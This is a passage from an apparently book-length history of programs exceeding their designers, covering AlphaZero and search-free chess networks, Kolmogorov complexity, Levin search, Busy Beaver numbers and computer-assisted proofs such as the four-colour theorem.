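The program then favours the move it has explored most often. Suppose the network initially gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the search tries A 320 times, B 1,200 times and C 80 times, it has found B to be better than the network's probabilities implied. Training then pushes the network towards 20, 75 and 5 per cent for that position, and pushes its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The next search starts from a slightly better network, so it finds better moves, and the network then learns from those.

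AlphaGo Zero's training resembles Samuel's second method, since both programs try to make a quick judgement agree with the result of a longer search. The important difference is that AlphaGo Zero had no list of features. Its network had to form its own, which Samuel had wanted his program to do but could not achieve. AlphaGo Zero could also check its scoring against the final result of each game, so its designers did not need an equivalent of Samuel's fixed value for pieces.

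AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days, over 29 million games, and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same procedure. For chess it trained for nine hours and played 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 28 and drawing 72. Critics objected that Stockfish had an unusual time limit and too little memory. In a fuller test published in 2018, AlphaZero played Stockfish 1,000 times under conditions closer to those of a tournament, winning 155 games and losing six.

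AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining only about 60,000 positions a second, against about 60 million for Stockfish. These figures understate AlphaZero's computation, because its network needed far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's evaluation did. Stockfish has since adopted the idea of using a neural network to help judge positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine and says that it combines such a network with alpha-beta pruning, which it still relies on.

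The learning still depended on enormous speed, which Ashby's restriction on lookahead does not limit. At an hour a game, a person who played for 2,000 hours a year would need 2,450 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million.

### How good is the judgement alone?

AlphaGo Zero's designers also tested its network without search, always playing the move the network rated most probable. They measured strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent.

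| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| The version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. Without the ability to look ahead, AlphaGo Zero would lose most of its advantage over the best human players.

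AlphaGo Zero's network was trained without human games. Even without search, it was rated only 89 points below the 2015 program, so it should have scored about 37 per cent against it. That program had used search to beat Fan Hui, a professional who was then European champion, by five games to none. Fan later advised DeepMind, and his name is on the AlphaGo Zero paper. If the ratings are a fair guide, the network could probably have beaten every one of its designers without search.

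*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without explicit search. Its designers took ten million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 assess every legal move in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the resulting 15 billion assessments. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes per game. Lichess ratings differ from official ones, and blitz favors a player that doesn't need time to think, so this rating doesn't mean that the network would beat a world champion in a slow game.

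The network learned from evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. Producing them took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about a twentieth of a second each. A person who could match one of Stockfish's evaluations every ten seconds would need about 4,750 years to supply them all. Stockfish did this searching before the game, and the network learned to predict what a search would have found.

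Representing Stockfish's scores differently during training also improved results. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested this change by training similar networks on the same data and evaluating them on 10,000 chess puzzles. The earlier 270-million-parameter network had already beaten AlphaZero's network without search. The new method closed the gap with AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's approach, is better evidence for Ashby's purpose because its networks learn from self-play instead of Stockfish's evaluations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as reaching grandmaster level with only the part of the network that proposes moves. It won all five of its games against a strong amateur rated above 2100, using one pass through the network per move. Five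 games against an amateur are a weak test of grandmaster strength, and the games it had learned from were still played with search.

Networks of this kind can also judge some positions that are difficult for a search. In a fortress, the side with far fewer pieces draws by setting up a defence that the opponent can't break. A search can look many moves ahead without detecting the draw, because nothing happens in those moves to reveal it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network called CF-240M finds the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluates the position as drawn.

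These networks are the closest anyone has come to the machine Ashby had in mind, but a program can look ahead even if nobody wrote a search into it. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined an older Leela network and found that, while choosing a move, it also represented the move it would probably make on its following turn. When they interfered with that information, its choices got worse. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't explore millions of positions, but nobody can be sure that it looks no further ahead than its designers do.

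Whatever goes on inside the networks, their judgement is not that of the people who set up the training, who could not have written down the numbers that produce it. In principle, those people could work out a network's next move by hand, but even a single pass through its 270 million numbers, at ten seconds each, would take about 375 working years and teach them very little about chess.

### Learning the machine's judgement

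A designer who can't find a program's moves today may find some of them after studying its games. Professional Go players have had an unusually good chance to do this, because strong programs became available to all of them within a few years of AlphaGo's match with Lee.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured the effect in a study published in 2023. They compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a Go program stronger than any human, and judged the quality of each move by the difference in the estimated chance of winning. This required 58 billion simulated continuations, or about 10,000 for each move.

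Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after programs overtook them. They also departed more often from earlier players' sequences, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The timing makes this believable, but the study can't separate the programs' influence from everything else that changed in professional Go over the same years. It also rates people's moves by a program's standards, so a player who copied a program's habits would tend to score well. Some of the improvement could be memorization. A professional can learn an opening from a program without understanding it, then return to the old way of playing once the opponent does something unexpected.

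Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to test understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero. They defined a concept as a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero's network produces as it processes a chess position, so a position can have more or less of a concept. They found candidates by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose with an inferior one and looking for a direction that distinguished the two. The final version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025.

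Many such directions are useless to a human player, so the researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn from examples of it and then do better on new ones. They also looked for concepts more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, since the aim was to teach grandmasters something new.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in total. All four scored higher in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

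If the puzzles were divided equally among the three stages, each stage had only 12 to 16. The smallest gain would then be one extra puzzle out of 16, which could easily be luck, and the largest would be five out of 12. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. It counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move, and did not test whether the players went on to win more games.

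Even so, it is encouraging that all four improved, because these players had very little left to learn from other people. The concepts came out of the network as lists of numbers without names, so the researchers gave the players no definitions. The grandmasters had to work out what the positions had in common. Samuel would probably have had to learn the same way from the checkers experts who couldn't tell him what they knew.

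## How much can come out of a short program, 1964 to 2025

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, a learning procedure and some random numbers, and ended with concepts that grandmasters could study. If Samuel was right that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, those concepts must somehow have been there from the start. Three mathematicians, Ray Solomonoff in 1964 and then Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin later in the 1960s, independently made this idea exact. They measured the information in a string of symbols by the length of the programs that print it.

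### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a program only has to print 0 a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program about a million bits long, which contains the results and prints them, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself, by a standard counting argument set out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

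Samuel's phrase now becomes a theorem with a very short proof. If a program p prints x, the shortest program that prints x can't be longer than p. Therefore:

K(x) ≤ length of p + c

The constant c allows for p being written in a different programming language from the one used to define K. In that case p needs a translator in front of it, and the translator's length is the same for every x.

This program, in the language Python, prints a trillion digits of pi:

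```
q, r, t, k, n, l, i = 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0
while i < 10**12:
    if 4*q + r - t < n*t:
        print(n, end="")
        q, r, n, i = 10*q, 10*(r - n*t), 10*(3*q + r)//t - 10*n, i + 1
    else:
        q, r, t, k, n, l = q*k, (2*q + r)*l, t*l, k + 1, (q*(7*k + 2) + r*l)//(t*l), l + 2
```

The program has fewer than 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at eight bits each. The trillion decimal digits it prints take up about 3.3 trillion bits, but their Kolmogorov complexity is at most 2,400 bits plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Changing the exponent from 12 to 13 makes the program print ten trillion digits without making it longer.

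The bound does restrict programs in other cases. Suppose the 50,000 subscribers in Ashby's telephone directory received their numbers in no particular order. Specifying which subscriber has which number then takes about 708,000 bits. No 2,400-bit program can print a typical directory of this kind, however long it runs, unless it gets the numbers from somewhere else.

If a program p reads data d and prints x, then K(x) is at most the length of p plus K(d) plus a constant. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games, so its bound included the information in those games. Random bits raise the bound too, since a very short program can toss a coin a million times and print a string with a complexity of about a million. But this is the weakest sense in which a machine can produce something new, and Bigelow had already objected to Ashby that randomness gives a machine no information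 about its problem.

### Paying for the computation

The theorem is too strong to support the conclusion people usually draw from it. A short program can go through every string of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the usual axioms, and print the first one that is. The complexity of that proof is therefore at most a few thousand bits, however many pages it fills. By this measure, Andrew Wiles added almost nothing to the axioms when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994.

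AlphaZero raises the same difficulty. Its rules and learning procedure are simple to describe, and a short program can generate numbers random enough for the training, so the finished network has low complexity despite its size. Finzi and colleagues think this shows a flaw in the measure, not that AlphaZero learned little, because the measure allows the reader of a program unlimited time to work out what follows from it.

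In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that takes time into account. The *logical depth* of a string is the running time that a shortest or nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program already contains them. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run. Bennett's example was a table of the positions of the Moon and planets. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the later positions, which is the kind of work Prony's adders were paid to do.

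Bennett allowed for nearly shortest programs because the shortest may be needlessly slow. The seven lines above are an example. The numbers they handle keep growing, so by a rough estimate a machine doing a billion operations a second would need about a billion years to reach the trillionth digit. Record-setting software reaches it in less than a day, so the digits of pi are much shallower than the short program suggests. It is hard to prove that anything is deep, because somebody may find a faster program that is only slightly longer.

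Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, so a person or machine has to do the long computation. A designer who writes a short program with a deep result supplies all the information but does hardly any of the computation. Whether the designer "could" have produced the result is then the earlier question about time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not help answer.

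Finzi and colleagues have tried to measure what an observer with limited time can learn from data. Among models that run within the time limit, they look for the one that describes the data most briefly, counting both the length of the model and the details it fails to predict. The length of that model is the data's *epiplexity*. By this measure computation can create information, which fits AlphaZero better. But even with an unproved assumption from cryptography, they could show only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, far more slowly than they observe in practice.

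### Can a closed system become more intelligent?

Some people have used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that an AI cut off from the world could never make itself more intelligent. *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) examines this argument, which starts from the fact that a program with no input and no source of randomness can increase its own complexity only slightly. The increase comes from having to specify how many steps the program has run, which takes about 40 bits for a trillion steps.

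A theorem supports the other premise, that harder problems need a more complex solver. Suppose a program could tell, for every program of up to n bits, whether it eventually stops. Anyone who had this solver could run all the programs that stop, collect what they print, and print a string that isn't on the list. The new string has a complexity greater than n, but the solver plus a few extra lines can print it, so the solver must be at least about n bits long.

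This seems to imply that a closed system can solve only so much, and must take in outside information to solve more. Yudkowsky replied that this mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one. A solver for n-bit programs needs at least about n bits, but having n bits doesn't make a system a solver, and adding random bits raises its complexity without teaching it any mathematics. The limit is also far off. Yudkowsky would have been astonished by a 500-state machine that could settle the question even for every machine with up to 50 states.

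One of Yudkowsky's examples is a program that simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the description of the tournament. In another, a 400-bit program simulates a universe in which life evolves and eventually builds a civilisation spanning galaxies. Everything that civilisation learns has a complexity of about 400 bits in total. The person who wrote the program is far more complex, because specifying one particular brain takes a great many bits, but Yudkowsky did not think this made the programmer better at mathematics than the civilisation.

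A program's ability can be entirely independent of its complexity, at least in mathematics and games, where the rules already settle the answers. The argument about closed systems is stronger for facts about the world. A sealed program cannot work out which number belongs to Ashby's plumber, however long it runs, and Thompson's evolution needed a real chip because nobody had written down how the chip's parts interact.

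Another argument came from experience. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a widespread view among AI researchers that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy", because every program designed to improve itself had stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The best-known cases were AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that appeared to work well at first. Hall replied that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Ten years later, AlphaGo Zero kept improving through 40 days of self-play, although only at Go.

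### A program that looks for programs

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a short program that finds other programs. It works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as Cole's problem of finding the factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, where multiplication is the check. The search goes through numbered phases, starting with k = 1:

1. Take every program of up to k bits, and run each one for 2<sup>k−L</sup> steps, where L is its length.
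2. Check whatever the programs print, and stop if an answer is correct.
3. Otherwise, add 1 to k and start again.

In phase 10, a program of 4 bits gets 64 steps and a program of 9 bits gets 2. Each extra bit halves a program's share, because it about doubles the number of possible programs. A suitable language can ensure that no program is the beginning of a longer one, and the shares in phase k then add up to at most 2<sup>k</sup> steps.

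Suppose some program of L bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check. The search succeeds no later than the first phase that gives this program T steps, when 2<sup>k</sup> is less than 2 × 2<sup>L</sup> × T. Each phase takes at most twice as many steps as the one before, so all of them together take fewer than 4 × 2<sup>L</sup> × T steps.

The factor 4 × 2<sup>L</sup> depends only on the length of the good program, so it stays the same as the numbers to be factored get longer. Levin's search is therefore as fast as the best possible method of factoring, apart from a constant factor. The same is true for any other problem whose answers can be checked quickly. The designer doesn't have to know the best method, or anything about factoring beyond how to multiply. In principle, this is a very clear case of a program finding what its designer could not.

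The constant makes the search useless in practice. A 100-bit program is only as long as a dozen characters of text, but finding it may take about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, times as long as running it. If the program solves the problem in one second, the search may take 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years on the same machine, about three trillion times the age of the universe. For a 20-bit program, the search would take 12 days, leaving out the small factor of 4.

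Program lengths depend on the language, so the designer can still influence the search by choosing the language. Someone who suspects that the answer involves remainders can choose one with a short command for taking them. If that shortens the good program from 100 bits to 90, the search runs about a thousand times faster. Samuel's list of checkers features similarly made useful ways of scoring a position quick to reach. Most of the practical difficulty in getting a machine to discover things is in shortening the search, and the means must come from either the designer or the machine's own experience.

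### Busy beavers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a competition to test how much a tiny program can do. The competitors are Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, and each starts on a tape full of zeros. Some never stop. Among those that do, the winner by the measure now in common use is the one that takes the most steps. That number of steps, S(n), is the nth Busy Beaver number. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

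Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state winner in 1989:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

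This machine writes four 1s in its first four steps and has erased two of them by the seventh. It stops after 47,176,870 steps. At ten seconds a step, a person would need 65 working years to follow it to the end. Yet there are only 16.7 trillion tables of this size, so 44 bits are enough to specify this one.

It took another 35 years to show that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops. Radó had considered even the four-state case entirely hopeless, and in 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved that case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. A group of mostly amateur researchers did it in 2024, and the proof checker Coq verified their proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs that they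 never stop. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time.

A six-state table takes 56 bits to specify, 12 more than a five-state one. The best six-state machine known, which a contributor called mxdys discovered in June 2025, was still the record in November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. It shows that:

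S(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8))

10↑↑3 means 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>, and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens. The next number is a tower of tens whose height is 10↑↑8, and the bound is a tower whose height is that number. The record it replaced, from earlier the same month, was a tower of about eleven million tens. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to help a journalist picture a number of that size by saying that many grains of sand would fill about the same number of universes. Dividing by the number of grains that fit in one universe makes no noticeable difference.

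In a comment on Aaronson's post, Shawn Ligocki, another busy beaver researcher, explained how the champions work. They repeat an operation until it leaves a particular remainder. The five-state champion multiplies each time. A six-state record-holder from 2022 roughly raises 10 to a power, and the latest one builds a tower of exponents.

No computer has run this machine until it stops, and none ever will. People know that it stops because they proved it by working out the combined effect of its steps. In this case, people can predict a result that the program could never produce in practice, however fast it ran.

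### Predicting a program without running it

The latest champion shows that there can be a shortcut to a program's result. A more ordinary example is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the total with one multiplication and a halving.

Mathematicians have proved that no method finds such shortcuts for every program. Suppose a predictor could determine, for any program and any time limit T, whether the program would print 1 within T steps, and took only a tenth of T steps to do it. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, prints 0 if the prediction is 1, and prints 1 otherwise. For a large enough T, this program finishes within the limit, so the prediction is wrong. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a careful version of this argument in 1965. It shows that some tasks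 need a certain amount of computation, whoever does them.

More strongly, no program can calculate Radó's number S(n) for every n. If one could, we could tell whether any given n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. Turing had already shown that no general method can do this.

These theorems apply to predictors that have to work for every program. They rarely establish anything about a particular program, and most claims that a given program can't be predicted without running it are conjectures. The physicist Stephen Wolfram popularised the idea in the 1980s and called it computational irreducibility.

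The six-state machine Antihydra shows how difficult a particular case can be. Its behaviour amounts to generating a sequence of whole numbers and keeping a score. The sequence starts with 8, and each later number is the previous one multiplied by 3, halved and rounded down if necessary, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The score starts at zero, rises by two for every even number and falls by one for every odd number. The machine stops only if the score falls below zero.

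If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the score should keep rising, and so far it has. BusyBeaverWiki records a simulation of 2<sup>38</sup> (about 275 billion) rounds, after which the score was over 137 billion. Blanchard and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the chance of the program ever stopping is less than one in 10<sup>224,000,000</sup>. But the numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved that they will keep behaving as if they were. The mathematician John Conway showed in 1972 that no general method can settle all questions of a similar type, but somebody may still settle this one.

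The game is a shortcut, since its first round replaces 47 steps of the machine and its sixth replaces 2,713. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) report in *At the Limits of Computability* that Google DeepMind's AI system found rules of this kind for eleven other six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, and proved them in the proof checker Lean. The rules make each machine much quicker to simulate, but nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven ever stops.

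For some larger machines, the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle whether the machine stops. Aaronson describes a 643-state machine that lists everything provable from the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms, so nobody can use them to prove the value of S(643) either. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a Twitter user reported in September 2026 having reduced the number of states to 256, starting from a machine found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A formal check was under way.

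Cryptographers rely on a more practical kind of unpredictability. They use short programs that stretch a secret key into a long string of bits, and assume that nobody without the key can tell the string from coin tosses in any reasonable time. Nobody has proved that such programs exist, but if they do, a designer can have the machine pick a key at random and keep it hidden, and will then be no better than anyone else at guessing the next bit, despite having written every line of the program. Turing informally made a similar assumption about his number program on the Manchester computer.

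## Proofs too long for a person to check, 1976 to 2026

For most of the history of mathematics, a person could read through a whole proof and check it. Philosophers call such a proof *surveyable*. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem with about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could check their work without using a computer again. People had long accepted that machines could outdo their designers at arithmetic, and now part of a proof had become the same kind of work.

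### Four colours

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours, provided each country is a single piece. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852. There are infinitely many maps, so no machine could prove it by colouring them one after another. Somebody first had to reduce the problem to a finite list of cases.

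Appel and Haken took their strategy from Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a faulty proof in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. If this map contained a country with three neighbours, we could merge that country with one of them, and the smaller map would need only four colours. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one free. The original map would then need only four colours, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if an argument of this kind rules it out.

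A list of arrangements is *unavoidable* if every map of the relevant kind must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible arrangements would prove the theorem. Kempe's list consisted of countries with two, three, four and five neighbours. He dealt correctly with the first three, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that his argument for five neighbours failed. Appel and Haken replaced that case with about 1,500 larger arrangements.

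They found their list with a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch had introduced, which gives each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner, the charges always add up to 12. On a football with 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons, for example, each pentagon has a charge of 1 and each hexagon has none. Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country must always end up with a positive charge. A list of all the surroundings in which this can happen is therefore an unavoidable list.

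Kempe had already ruled out countries with fewer than five neighbours. Suppose every country with five neighbours gives a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour that has seven or more. The country keeps some charge only if it borders a country with five or six neighbours. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of those neighbours have five neighbours each, and then two of those six must border each other. Countries with more than seven neighbours can't gain enough to become positive. Every remaining map therefore contains a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six neighbours. But nobody can show that these pairs are reducible, so this rule doesn't prove the theorem.

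The rules that worked were far more complicated. The final version had 487 of them, according to the historian of mathematics Robin Wilson in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016). Appel and Haken went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while the computer tested some 2,000 arrangements for reducibility. For each arrangement, the program checked whether every possible colouring of the surrounding ring of countries would extend to the inside, if necessary after swapping colours. A ring of 6 countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14, the largest in the proof, has 199,291.

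Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one difficult arrangement by hand would take five years of 40-hour weeks. If the average arrangement took a tenth as long, the 1,834 in their original list would have taken about 900 working years, or the full 40-year careers of 23 people. A large institution could have done that much work, but people make errors in checks this long.

The human ideas greatly reduced the computing time. In 1970 Heesch sent Haken a scheme that led to about 8,900 arrangements, with rings of up to 18 countries. Appel and Haken later calculated that a thousand arrangements with rings of that size would take more than 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, on a fast computer. Their own rules produced a list that took about 1,200 hours.

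But some of the ideas came from the program. For about three years, Appel and Haken developed a program that looked for unavoidable lists, changing it every couple of weeks in response to its output. They recalled that it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies often much cleverer than their own. In their view, it had "surpassed its creators" in some of the intellectual as well as the mechanical work. This is only their recollection, and they carried out the final version of the rules by hand because rewriting the program would have been too much work. Still, they knew every instruction in the program and thought it had found things they would not have tried.

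The machine's part of the proof held up better than the human part. Other programs on other computers confirmed the reducibility tests. The argument that the list was unavoidable filled more than 400 pages of microfiche, which Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to check. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40 per cent of it for a master's thesis in 1981 and found a significant error, and other people found more. Appel and Haken corrected the errors in a book in 1989. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994) gave a simpler proof along the same lines, with 633 arrangements, that still needed a computer.

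### Checkers and coloured numbers

In 2007 Schaeffer and the rest of the Chinook team solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. There are about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, but the team didn't need to examine them all, because proving that a player can draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the start until they reached positions with known results. The proof took about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations, which would take a person 32 million years at ten seconds each. People devised the method and chose which openings to analyse, and the computers did the calculations.

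A problem about whole numbers led to a much longer proof. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that we can't in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not from 1 to 7,825.

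There are about 10<sup>2355</sup> ways to colour 7,825 numbers, too many to test one at a time, so Heule and colleagues translated the problem into logic. Each number gets a statement, such as "5 is red", which is either true or false. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, adds two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is not. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples, which makes 18,944 conditions. Programs called SAT solvers search for a way to make all the conditions in such a list true, or show that there is none.

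If a number belongs to only one triple, the solver can ignore that triple, because we can colour the number last and give it whatever colour the triple needs. Repeating this step leaves about 3,700 numbers. Swapping red and blue throughout turns any solution into another, so the solver can also fix the colour of one number in advance.

Most of the remaining saving comes from choices that force others. If 3 and 4 are both red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue as well, 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². A solver follows these consequences until it needs to make another choice or runs into a contradiction. A contradiction eliminates every colouring that includes the choices that led to it, no matter how many numbers are still uncoloured.

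Heule and colleagues combined two kinds of solver. A look-ahead solver split the problem into about a million cases. Before each split, it tried candidate numbers in both colours and chose one that simplified the problem well. A second kind of solver finished each case. Whenever it reached a contradiction, it identified the choices responsible and added a condition forbidding that combination for the rest of the search. The whole calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores, equivalent to more than four years on a single core.

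The result shows that no good colouring of the first 7,824 numbers can be extended to include 7,825. For example, 7,825 forms one triple with 625 and 7,800 and another with 5,180 and 5,865, so it can't be either colour if the first pair is red and the second is blue.

One half of the answer is much easier to check than the other. Anyone with a good colouring of the first 7,824 numbers can check all 9,465 triples by hand in about 26 hours, at ten seconds a triple. Cole's factors of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 were likewise much easier to check than to find. For 7,825, a proof has to show that every colouring fails, and the solvers' proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading one character a second would need about six million years to read it.

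Each line is still simple. A typical line adds a condition to the list. To check it, a program assumes that the new condition is false, follows the forced choices, and confirms that they lead to a contradiction. The last line is a condition that nothing can satisfy, which shows that no colouring exists. Heule and colleagues had a program verify the whole proof, and they published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

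People translated the problem into logic, decided how to combine the solvers, and devised the heuristics for choosing which number to split on, but nobody chose the million cases. Appel and Haken had worked through their 487 rules by hand, whereas the people who proved this result could not have said beforehand what most of its cases would be. The proof also gives no simple reason why colouring fails at 7,825 and not at some other number. A much shorter proof may exist, but nobody has found one.

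### Is a computer run a proof?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. We usually come to know a theorem by following its proof. One step of this proof is that a computer ran certain programs and reported success, and we believe this because of our experience with computers. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on an experiment. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000) describes mathematicians who had the same complaint, saying that they had seen only a plan for attacking the problem by computer and the results of an "experiment".

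Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon who proves many important theorems and then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check. The other Martians are so impressed by him that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was a similar appeal to authority. We have better evidence that computers are reliable than that Simon is, but it comes from observing them, not from mathematics.

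Paul Teller replied the following year that people need to survey a proof to check that it is one, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation by hand depends on experience too. Someone who accepts a long sum has to believe that whoever did it was careful and copied the figures correctly.

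Tyler Burge went further in 1998, arguing that we are entitled to rely on memory, and on what other people tell us, unless we have a reason for doubt, and that the same can be true of a computer. A person who reaches the last line of a long proof relies on having remembered the earlier lines correctly, but we don't usually say the proof contains a hidden experiment on that person's memory. We have to look at a computer's printout to learn the result, just as we have to listen to people to learn what they think, but facts about the printout need not be part of our justification for believing the result.

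Burge's comparison is a good reply to the charge that computers have made mathematics a different kind of knowledge, but it is less help in deciding how far to trust a particular computer run. By Burge's standard, William Shanks was entitled to trust his own copying of the digits of pi, but he still made a mistake. Independent checks are as important for computer proofs as they were for pi.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys says a process has *epistemic opacity* for someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is correct. In a stronger form, the person could never know them all because of their nature. The Pythagorean triples proof is opaque in this stronger sense to everyone alive, because no lifetime is long enough to learn all its steps. The proof is still within human capacity in principle, since anybody can check a line of it and could check every line with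 unlimited time.

A proof can be opaque whether a person or a program wrote it. A long calculation by Prony's adders was opaque to Prony, and a mathematician who relies on a specialist's theorem may never have read its proof. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* discusses the role of trust and consensus in the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians completed without computer proofs of this kind.

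### A small program to trust

A proof checker reduces the amount of software that people have to trust, although it doesn't make a long proof surveyable. It works on proofs in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, Q follows from P and "if P, then Q". A small program called the kernel checks every step against these rules. The kernel examines only the finished steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a solver or an AI model found the proof, or whether they understood it.

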